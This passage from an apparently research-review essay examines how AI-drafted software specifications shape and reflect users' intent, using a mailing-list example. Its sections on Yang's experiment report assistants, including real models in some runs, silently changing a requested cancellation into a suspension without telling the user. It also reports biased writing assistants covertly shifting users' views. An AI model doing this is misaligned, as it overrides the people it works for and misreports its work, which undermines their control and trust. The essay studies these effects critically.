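One team did compare spec-driven runs with direct prompting, and reported the results in a Reddit post that Agarwal and colleagues quote. The spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months, the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". This is one post about one team, which may have lacked the data to detect a modest gain. I would still put it alongside the interviews, because it at least compared two ways of working.

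Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come mostly from the person working out her goals before she hands the task over, and much less from the agent having a document. This would explain both reports. If so, any habit that made her plan first would work about as well. They propose an experiment in which some agents receive a specification, others don't receive one even though the person has written it, and the rest work on tasks for which nobody wrote one.

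If they are right, the manager gains little from a draft that she approves unread. But she may not have to write it herself. Five interviewees said that an agent's draft had exposed gaps in their own intent, and only one of the five usually reviewed specifications in full. Reading line 2 alone might make the manager ask whether she wants one copy per household.

A specification can also help by telling the agent things it doesn't know. In SWE-Clar, having the complete requirements helped agents more than interviewing the client did, but those requirements came from real clients. When a model drafts a specification from a short prompt and the existing code, the implementing agent could have worked out most of it without the draft, apart from whatever the person added.

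### Instruction files written by models and by people

Experiments on a related document, the instruction file, give some idea of what model-written text adds. Many projects include this file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and coding agents read it before every task. It describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. Developers can write the file themselves or have an agent read the project and write it.

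*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents attempted 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no instruction file and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied one. Each agent attempted the tasks both without a file and with one that a model had written using the vendor's recommended command. On the 138 tasks, it also worked with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if it passed hidden tests.

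| Instruction file, compared with none | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300 | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by a model | 138 | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect, so none of these changes in success is distinguishable from chance. The developers' files beat the models' files when Gloaguen and colleagues compared them directly (p = 0.038). This is moderate evidence, since it was one of four comparisons. Files from stronger models were not consistently better.

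The agents did act on the files. They used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Most of the model-written files contained overviews, but these did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out model-written files for now, and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project doesn't already document.

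In a smaller experiment that followed in July, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, with three attempts at each. The agents worked with no instructions, with the project's own file in full, or with a set of reference pages to consult when needed. For two of the projects, those pages were generated by software and were 10 to 18 times as long as the project's file.

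| What the agent had | Claude Code: tasks passed | Codex: tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The project's own file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small and point in opposite directions for the two agents. With so few tasks, the experiment would have missed a true 30-point effect about four times in ten, so by itself it can't rule out a useful gain. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative. In one, the agent had to renew a login before it expired, but wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. Khatri attributes such failures to a lack of engineering skill, which more facts about the project would not have supplied.

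A warning in the file for a project called opshin, that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, did seem to help. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with the project's file. It also finished about 24% sooner with the file, but these results come from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such effect.

Neither experiment tested a specification for a vague request. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the 138 tasks as detailed descriptions, and Khatri used the descriptions that developers had attached to their finished changes, so the agents already had much of the information about what the client wanted. Even so, the warning about the slow tests resembles lines 1 and 6 of the manager's draft, in that the agent could have learned it only by asking someone or by running into the problem.

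## How a model's draft changes what people ask for

The marketing manager supplied two of the nine lines in her draft specification. Suppose she reads and approves all nine, including line 2, "Each household receives one copy," though she had never thought about households before. The line may match what she had wanted all along, or she may have had no view and would have approved "Each customer receives one copy" just as readily.

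### Reporting a preference or constructing one

Some psychologists think that people who state a preference are reporting, more or less accurately, one they already have. Others think people often construct a preference while they are choosing, so it depends partly on how they are asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of experiments that favour the second view.

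In one of these experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets like this one.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 12 chips, 11 times in 12 | 24 chips, once in 12 | 9 chips |
| Riskier | 79 chips, 2 times in 12 | 5 chips, 10 times in 12 | 9 chips |

When people had to choose, they picked each bet about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the riskier one higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the riskier one higher. Slovic proposed that people who are choosing focus more on the odds, while people who are setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it imprecisely, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

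The manager could similarly contradict herself if the agent asked about the same rule in two ways. If it asks whether a home with two customers should get two catalogues, she may think of postage and say no. If it asks whether to leave some loyal customers without a catalogue, she may think of sales and say no again.

If the manager forms her preference as she answers, a model that picks the options and their order helps shape the goal. A human analyst who interviews a client does this too. There may be no single intent she would have formed without the draft, because a colleague's question or last year's list would have influenced her instead.

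Some preferences are firmer than this. The manager was clear from the start that nobody should delete the old orders. Slovic also notes that economists eventually eliminated the contradictory answers in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. A manager will have had some feedback of this kind after sending out ten catalogues, but none before her first.

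### Writing with a one-sided assistant

The best evidence that a model's text can change people's views comes from research on writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

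Independent judges' ratings of the posts showed that each assistant had moved the text towards its side by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. The writers' own opinions shifted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect on the text was smaller but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes writing, so haste explains only part of it. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the suggestions opposed their own view, only 30% said they were unbalanced.

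*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) says the first experiment shifted attitudes to standardised testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand. People who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while the control group did not.

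*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this can happen. Participants in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The manager could likewise agree with every line of her draft even though the model had chosen the ideas in it.

Researchers built these assistants to push one side, whereas presumably nobody has told the manager's agent to favour households. But the agent's draft is still one-sided, because it states one rule and doesn't mention the alternatives. The manager's views on catalogues are probably also weaker than most people's views on social media. Both differences make it hard to apply the effect sizes to specifications.

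### Examples and first drafts

Designers who have seen an example tend to repeat its features without realising it, which researchers call design fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues gave 60 people with some design experience 20 minutes to sketch characters for a chatbot. The brief included an example with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people worked without help, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use Midjourney, an AI image generator.

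The researchers' estimates imply that a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the 14 features when people had no help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. The evidence that Midjourney increased fixation is strong, but the small difference between it and image search suggests that most of the effect comes from seeing any pictures. The experiment measured copying from a human-drawn example in the brief, so it is better evidence that AI images failed to free people from an existing starting point than that the images became a new one.

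In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and another 400 write pitches for a camera, half of them with an AI assistant. Most people with the assistant asked for at least one full draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches). They then edited heavily. The assistant's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the finished texts were, by measures of meaning and style. But on 19 of 28 such comparisons, the finished texts were still more alike than texts people wrote without the assistant.

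After editing, the AI-assisted stories were about as varied in wording as those written without AI, but their narrative structure and style remained more alike. Similarly, the manager might rewrite every sentence of her draft but leave the household rule in place. People with more experience of AI also kept more of its text, so practice with these tools may not help.

The closest evidence on requirements predates language models that could draft them. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019) reports two controlled experiments in which designers received the same list of wishes under different names. When the list called them "requirements", the designs were less original but more practical. The paper suggests presenting wishes more informally and tentatively to reduce this effect. Spec-driven tools do the opposite when they write a model's guess as "THE SYSTEM SHALL". But the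 designers were working from somebody else's requirements, while the manager is approving her own.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes interviews with 12 people who used a writing assistant that produced a plan and then a draft. Seven of them turned to the task material only after the assistant had presented both. Most of the 12 therefore first read the material with the model's interpretation already in mind, though this doesn't prove anchoring.

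### A letter that changed the decision

The experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to the manager's situation, because people gave an instruction and then approved a document that was supposed to carry it out. The 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter supporting it. Then a leading investor pulled out. All the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

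The assistant's replies followed a script. For some participants, it wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and didn't tell them about the change. Participants could read the whole letter, ask for changes, or decide not to send it.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Finally said they wanted suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
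| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% | 43% |
| Wrote a suspension without saying so | 12% | 75% | 13% | 70% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% | 57% |
| Questioned or opposed the decision openly (three versions) | 47–60% | 0% | 40–53% | 57–65% |

The 70% in the last column overstates the letter's influence, because 43% of people changed their minds even when the assistant did as they asked. The difference, about 27 percentage points, is a better estimate. People who received the altered letter were also no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

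Some of the people who changed their minds may have been right to, since suspending the investment kept their options open. In the clearest failures, 11 of the 60 people who got the altered letter sent the suspension and then said they wanted to cancel. Yang asked them only afterward, so it is unclear whether they misread the letter or changed their minds twice.

Real models sometimes make this kind of substitution. Yang gave six models, since superseded, a conversation in which a user changed their mind about a stock market listing, decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the email said the company was pausing the listing. The conversations were designed to provoke a conflict, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

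### What a draft can reveal

If the manager had no preference about households, the draft can't have overridden one. It may have helped her notice a question she didn't know existed. Some practitioners report that drafting clarified their aims, and conversation logs provide some evidence that this is common.

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, used language models to trace who introduced each requirement in 638 real conversations with chatbots. People did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals, while the models contributed more to the specific requirements than to the overall direction. The researchers also looked at 30 requirements that users stated themselves after some influence from the model. In 60% of these, the user was adding a requirement or asking for a change in response to something the model had produced, such as a draft.

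The manager might do this with line 5, which keeps the record with the latest order in each household. Reading it, she might remember that people move house and add that each customer's newest address should replace the old one. Maria Keller would then not be sent a second catalogue. The model wrote nothing about moving house, but the manager might not have thought of it without a draft to read.

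*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes using this deliberately. The model would produce a rough draft or a short finished sample before doing the whole task, so that people could recognise what they want and correct the rest. Jo and Raghavan's writers often worked this way, reading a draft and then prompting again with more specific preferences. They probably could not have given all those preferences at the start.

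In simulated conversations, Kim and colleagues found that the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the user gave only vague directions. Having more requirements made no measurable difference to the quality of the result. In a study of ten people, nine noticed things about their own collaboration that they had missed until a tool showed them who had contributed what. One of them agreed with the final output but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". This may not have been a complaint, since few people want to make every micro decision.

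### Telling help from steering

A change of mind could reflect either help or steering, and one way to tell them apart is to vary the draft. Suppose researchers gave half of a large group of managers a draft with the household rule, and the other half the same draft with one catalogue per customer. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second ended up with the household rule, the draft would have determined the choice for about 70% of them. If the figures were 90% and 85%, most managers would have reached the same rule from either draft, and the draft would mainly have helped them get there.

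Dependence on the draft is harmless if the managers don't care which rule they get. To find out, researchers could write down each manager's goals beforehand and later ask how satisfied they are. Satisfaction with the document itself would be a poor measure, because people in the writing experiments seemed to come to agree with a model's suggestions. Confidence in the decision may be a poor measure too, since it didn't differ detectably between the groups in Yang's experiment. It would be better to ask after the catalogues have gone out and the complaints have come in, or to see whether the managers keep the same rule next year.

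Nobody appears to have run this experiment on software specifications. The claim that drafts steer specifications is an inference from studies of essays, stories, sketches and one hypothetical investment. The effect could be smaller for specifications, because people can notice when the resulting program does the wrong thing, and an essay doesn't provide that feedback. It could also be larger, because a specification contains many dull lines about which the reader has no prior opinion.

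### Remedies that researchers have tested

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in people's attitudes.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) observes that people tend to skip setting out their goals and success criteria before they use AI. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who came up with their own ideas before using a language model ended up with ideas less similar to the model's than people who used it from the start. They also felt more autonomy and ownership, but these results don't show that their ideas suited them better. Thinking first also may not be enough to keep people's work distinct, since Jo and Raghavan's story writers had up to five minutes to plan before they could use AI, and their stories still came out more alike.

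Rewards and the form of the model's help can also matter. When Jo and Raghavan paid people for originality instead of quality, the AI-assisted camera pitches became more varied on six of seven measures of meaning and style, though the result for stories was inconclusive. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared an ordinary chat window with comments attached to specific passages of the writer's own text. With the comments, people pasted in fewer words and felt more in control, and their revisions were about as good. An agent could comment on the manager's specification in this way, but she would have to write it first.

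Yang recommends that an assistant tell the user, outside the document, about any material departure from the request and get explicit approval for it. This seems sensible, although the experiment didn't test it. The experiment did test having the assistant ask permission before giving an opinion, which reduced the share of people who sent any letter from 88% to 61%. Yang would therefore reserve such pauses for decisions with high enough stakes.

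Offering several drafts is an obvious remedy, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Users of a goal-setting tool in *From Intention to Text* (2026) asked for alternatives so they would have to think about the suggestions. But drafts from one model may share the same assumptions. *FocusGen* (2026) similarly criticizes existing design tools for helping people explore options they know they are missing but not perspectives they never thought to look for.

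For the mailing list, the manager could spend two minutes writing down what she wants before she opens the draft. That would protect the goals she already has, such as keeping the old orders, but she can't write down a preference about households until something makes her think of them. She needs a draft for that, or preferably two, one that sends the couple at Station Road a single catalogue and one that sends them a copy each. But if both drafts mark the spare records inactive, she won't learn from comparing them that Tom may stop getting the newsletter.

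## Checking a specification against what was meant

Once the marketing manager has a specification, a computer can check the finished mailing list against it. Checking the specification itself is harder, because it has to match what she meant, and she may not have told anyone. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is anything that reliably gives the right answer.

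Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, proposes that a model translate an informal request into statements that a computer can check. The person would answer questions only where a misunderstanding is likely, rather than check every line. Lahiri calls this intent formalization. Tools such as Spec Kit don't go this far because they write specifications in ordinary language. A computer can't test a program against "each household receives one copy", for example, until somebody defines "household".

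The argument assumes that the user has made up her mind and has the authority to decide, which isn't true of every choice in the manager's draft.

### From examples to proofs

Lahiri's main example, "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", is close to the manager's request. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or discarding every number that appears more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. An agent that applied the second reading to households would send no catalogue to 40 Station Road.

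Someone who wants [1,3,4] can express that in several forms that a computer can check.

| Form | For this request | What the computer does | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example test | [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4] | Runs the program on that list | Whether one result is right |
| Contract | The result contains exactly those numbers that appear once in the original | Checks the rule each time the program runs | Whether a general rule is right in every case |
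| Full formal specification | The same rule in logical notation, plus anything else the program must guarantee | Tries to prove that the program obeys it for every possible list | Whether the formulas cover everything that matters |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a notation for one kind of task | Generates the program from the description | Whether the description is right |

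Judging examples takes the least effort. The manager can look at three customers and say who should get a catalogue, but her answer doesn't settle who else should get one. A rule covers every customer, so she has to think of the awkward cases herself. She might approve "one catalogue per home address" without remembering that the customer table lists a block of forty flats under a single street address, so the whole block would get one catalogue.

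A proof gives the strongest guarantee because it covers inputs that nobody thought to test. But it guarantees only what the specification's formulas require. Few marketing managers can read Dafny, one of the languages used to write these formulas.

Domain-specific languages can work very well where people have already settled the intent. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which agents translated the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of data formats. A compiler then produced provably correct programs for reading data in 20 of those formats. Engineers had written and published these standards beforehand, whereas the mailing list has only an eight-word request and the manager's answers.

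The different forms can also support each other. The manager could judge a few examples, and a computer could use her answers to test a formula that she never reads.

### Scoring a specification with examples

Lahiri turned soundness (accepting correct results) and completeness (rejecting incorrect ones) into tests in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024). The tests need only an input and its correct output, so they can be run before anyone writes a program. The specification is sound on that example if it accepts the correct output. To measure completeness, a tool alters the output in several ways and counts how many of the altered versions the specification rejects:

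completeness = wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs tried

Suppose a program must find the elements that two lists share. For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the correct output is [2,3]. A loose specification might require only that every output element be in both lists and that no element repeat. A tighter specification also requires every shared element to appear in the output.

| Output | What is wrong with it | Loose specification | Tighter specification |
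|---|---|---|---|
| [2,3] | Nothing | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2] | Leaves out 3 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [] | Leaves out 2 and 3 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2,3,4] | 4 is only in the second list | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2,2,3] | Repeats 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1,2,3] | 1 is only in the first list | Rejects | Rejects |

Both specifications are sound on this example. The loose one catches three of the five errors and scores 0.6, while the tighter one catches all five and scores 1. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the loose specification, and a verifier could prove it.

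In Dafny, the correction changes one symbol. "If an element is in the output, then it is in both lists" becomes "an element is in the output if and only if it is in both lists". The separate rule against repeats has to stay, because [2,2,3] contains both shared elements and nothing else, so it satisfies the corrected condition despite the repeated 2.

GPT-4 wrote a specification with this gap, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". Lahiri's test, which used different lists, also gave it 0.6. At least two other specifications rated "strong" were too weak. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the answer be at least as large as every difference. Given a list of people's ages, a program could answer "one million" and pass.

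Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications, and its scores agreed with the reviewers' ratings in most cases, so the reviewers weren't generally careless. A missing requirement is easy to overlook because every line in the specification is true.

The examples a person gives to show what they want can also be wrong, and the tool found errors in them. Someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed the test.

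The completeness score depends on which wrong outputs the tester tries. If [3] replaced [2,3,4] in the table, the loose specification would catch only two of the five errors. Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Lahiri accepted the shared elements in any order. A person who wanted them sorted would call [3,2] wrong, but both specifications accept [3,2].

The manager's draft has the same difficulty. A tester could expose its gap by adding a list that has Maria Keller down for two catalogues to the examples of wrong output. But the tester would first have to know that both records belong to the same Maria and that she should get only one catalogue.

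A program can pass verification even if its specification misstates what the user wanted. In Lahiri's data, GPT-4 was asked to discard every repeated number but wrote a program and specification that kept one copy of each. The two matched, so the program passed. The error showed up only when the human reviewers and Lahiri's tool compared the specification with what the user had wanted. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that a specification may be enough to verify one program and still accept incorrect ones. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), existing code can also mislead a model into writing a specification that doesn't fit the requirement.

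### Asking about cases where programs disagree

Someone still has to choose which examples to show the person. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that looks for examples on which several plausible programs give different results.

1. The person describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
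3. The system runs every test on every program.
4. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the person whether the proposed output is right.
5. The person answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the function shouldn't have to handle that input. In another version, she can supply the correct output herself.
6. The system discards the programs that contradict her answer and asks about another test, up to a set limit.
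7. It returns the tests she approved and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

To rank the tests, TiCoder divides the smaller group of programs by the larger:

score = min(programs that pass, programs that fail) ÷ max(programs that pass, programs that fail)

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the manager, six with the email rule and four with the household rule. If nobody in a sample of customers shares an email or home address, all ten programs give the same list, so a test on that sample scores 0. For the three records from the start, the email programs would send catalogues to Maria and Tom at Station Road. The household programs would send two to Maria, one to each of her addresses. A test with either list as its expected output scores 4/6, or about 0.67.

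The manager would probably reject both lists, because she doesn't want two catalogues at Station Road and can see that Maria shouldn't get two either. Her answers would eliminate all ten programs, which is useful to know. She would learn it by looking at three customers, whereas nothing in the nine-line draft suggested that Maria would get two catalogues.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 Python programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each did three short tasks. For each task, the researchers had prepared four faulty programs from GPT-3.5 and one correct one, and participants had to say which program, if any, was correct. They did one task without questions, one after judging two proposed outputs, and one after supplying the outputs for two tests themselves.

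| | No questions | Judged proposed outputs | Supplied the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Self-reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load are statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Some of the gain probably came from having fewer programs to read, since the researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate one or two of the faulty ones. The study is from 2024, and newer models would make fewer mistakes on exercises this short. The result is better evidence that concrete examples help people judge code than of how much a developer would gain today.

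A larger test used the benchmark's reference programs, instead of people, to answer the questions. On one set of exercises, GPT-4-turbo's top-ranked program was right 70% of the time with no questions, 81% after one yes-or-no question and 83% after five. An older model, text-davinci-003, went from 49% to 68% after one question and 78% after five. GPT-4-turbo started higher and gained less, mostly from the first question. Fakhoury and colleagues describe these figures as an upper bound because people can misunderstand a question and answer it wrongly.

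Participants misunderstood some questions. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the system had proposed it, and approving a model's draft carries the same risk. But in another task, all the participants rejected a wrong output, so they didn't simply agree with whatever they saw.

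A single wrong answer can make the system discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that people can skip a question. The manager should be able to say that she doesn't know yet how many catalogues a couple should get.

Later work changes how the question is asked or how the answer is used. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes an image-editing system that asks multiple-choice questions, with each answer standing for a different reading of the request. If a user's example fits both "blur people who aren't smiling" and "blur people who aren't blonde", the system can describe an imaginary picture on which the two programs would give different results. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) proposes saving the person's answer in a form that a computer can run in later tasks. An agent that changed the mailing list next spring would then find out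 whether its new rule contradicted what the manager had said about Maria and Tom.

These methods can produce a question about a reading only if at least one candidate program implements it. If all ten programs used the email rule, they would agree about Maria and Tom, and the manager would never get the question.

### How well people judge general rules

If examples leave too much open, the person could read the specification's rules. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well programmers do this. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a one- or two-line rule that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written about its output. Participants assumed the function was correct and decided whether the rule described it accurately.

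The participants judged 74% of the correct rules accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. An incorrect rule, by Kaufman and Murali's definition, rejects at least one correct result, so the participants were failing to notice unsound specifications.

One of the functions found the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect rule looked plausible, but for [1,1,2] and [1,4] it rejected the correct output, [1], because it compared that output with a list that still had both copies of 1. A reader has to think of a list with a repeated element to see the problem. If TiCoder showed the person those two lists and asked whether [1] was right, she would only need to know that she didn't want repeats.

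The two studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing their percentages doesn't show how much easier examples are. The functions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were also short, and the participants could program. The manager, checking a long formal specification, would have neither advantage.

Explaining the rules in English didn't improve participants' accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations lowered accuracy compared with accurate ones. They also raised participants' confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5, compared with no explanation. If a model explains its own formula incorrectly, the explanation may make the manager more willing to approve the formula.

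Participants were somewhat better at noticing weak rules. Their ratings of how fully a rule described a function rose with the share of bugs the rule could detect, although the correlation was only 0.18.

*Viverra* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions about programs more accurately and more quickly when they could see notes about the code's behaviour. But a verifier had already established that the notes were true, so the workers only had to understand them. Kaufman and Murali's programmers also had to catch false statements, as does anyone approving a specification written by a model.

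Pictures may help people check a specification when explanations don't. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses a tool that draws formulas about time as timelines, so that people without training can inspect them. A timeline is closer to an example than to a paraphrase, because it shows which events a formula allows and when.

### Formal languages that lay people can read

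Another approach is to make the formal language itself readable, as Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. They agree with Lahiri that only the user can confirm that a specification matches her intent, so they designed a specification language for her to read.

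A specification in Astrogator is called a formal query. For the request "Move the file at /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt", the query is:

move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"

The query reads like slightly stilted English, and every word in it has an exact definition. "Remote" specifies that both locations are on the computer Ansible manages, not the one giving the instructions. The original request left this unclear. The language also hides technical details that the user can't be expected to check. She can write "install numpy", and a database supplies the name each operating system uses for that software.

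The user reads the query and confirms it. A model then writes a program, and the verifier checks it against the query. The query leaves some details open, such as who should own a new file, so the verifier can also list what the program assumes or adds, for the user to approve.

Councilman and colleagues tested the verifier on 1,260 programs that six models had written for 21 tasks. Of these, 334 were correct. The verifier accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones, so about 80% of the programs it accepted were correct.

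Of the 70 incorrect programs the verifier accepted, 61 would have worked if some further assumption held, such as a particular user account already existing. The verifier can report these assumptions, but somebody has to read them and recognise which are unreasonable. Seven others did more than they should have. In one task, a program had to restart a computer if necessary, and some programs restarted it every time. The verifier accepted them because the query covered what to do when a restart was needed but didn't forbid one otherwise. For the same reason, the manager's list needed a rule about keeping every address.

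The 83% and 92% measure how well the verifier compares programs with queries, not how well the queries capture what users want, because Councilman and colleagues wrote all the queries by hand. They expect a language model could write the queries but didn't test this, and no lay users read the queries in the evaluation. The query language is also small, covering mainly files, software and user accounts. Councilman and colleagues doubt the approach would suit a general-purpose language such as Python, because the readable version would either leave out too much or fill up with technical detail.

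For the mailing list, someone could define a few exact terms, such as "household", "current address" and "skip for this mailing". The manager could then read "for each household, keep one customer; skip the others for this mailing", and Tom would stay on the newsletter. But whoever defined the terms would have to know in advance that skipping a mailing differs from deactivating a customer.

### Comparing two readings of the same request

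All these methods need the person to judge something. A system can reduce her part further by having a model write the specification many times and keeping the most common version. This works badly if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

In an example from *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 30 specifications for the task of finding the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or answering −1 if there isn't one. Five were right, but eight shared an error that allowed the answer −1 for any list, so a vote would choose the wrong version.

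Their alternative has the model express the request in two new formal languages. The model first writes ten draft specifications. A program cuts the drafts into fragments, which become the vocabulary of each language. It cuts in different places for each language, so each draft has a different structure in each. The model then writes ten specifications in each language. The system accepts a specification only if a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, can prove it equivalent to one in the other language. Because the model has to work out the meaning again with different fragments, it should be less likely to make the same mistake twice.

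Dai and colleagues compared this with voting and with a "round trip", in which the model translates a specification into English and back and keeps it if the meaning survives. They used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. The table gives the share of accepted specifications that were correct, meaning that they accepted the correct outputs and rejected every faulty program in the test. (Dai and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from Lahiri.)

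| Problems and model | Voting | Round trip | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 36% | 24% | 44% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 59% | 54% | 68% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 63% | 71% | 69% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 11% | 50% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 44% | 33% | 56% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 58% | 41% | 64% |

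Using two languages gave the best result in five of the six settings. Dai and colleagues report average relative gains of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench over the best alternative. Between 31% and 56% of the specifications that passed the comparison were wrong, so somebody would still need to check them. The models were small and inexpensive, and stronger ones might do better.

The method also leaves most problems unresolved. It accepted a specification for about 30% of the HumanEval+ problems and 9% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. This caution is reasonable because the model's first drafts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the problems, so voting must have accepted wrong specifications for many of the others. A system can pass unresolved problems to a person, but that person would have no reason to check a specification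 the system had wrongly accepted.

### What agreement can't prove

Suppose a model reads a request correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If two readings of the request were independent, both would be right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. Agreement would raise the chance that they were right from 60% to 69% (36 ÷ 52). But if both readings depended on the same missing fact, they would always agree, and the chance would stay at 60%.

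Using two languages makes readings somewhat more independent. When two specifications for a LiveCodeBench problem were both wrong, they had the same meaning 10% of the time if the model wrote them in one language and 6% of the time if it used two. On HumanEval+, the figure fell only from 25% to 22%. Both readings still come from the same model, description and ten drafts.

Using a different model for each reading may not help either. Councilman and colleagues asked six models to write a program to copy a file from one location to another, meaning both locations to be on the remote computer. All six wrote programs that copied it from the controlling computer instead. In the later test of Astrogator, none of the 60 programs for a similar request was correct, but the verifier accepted 49 because they would have worked if the controlling computer had held a file with the right contents. Comparing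 these models would have shown strong agreement on something the researchers didn't want.

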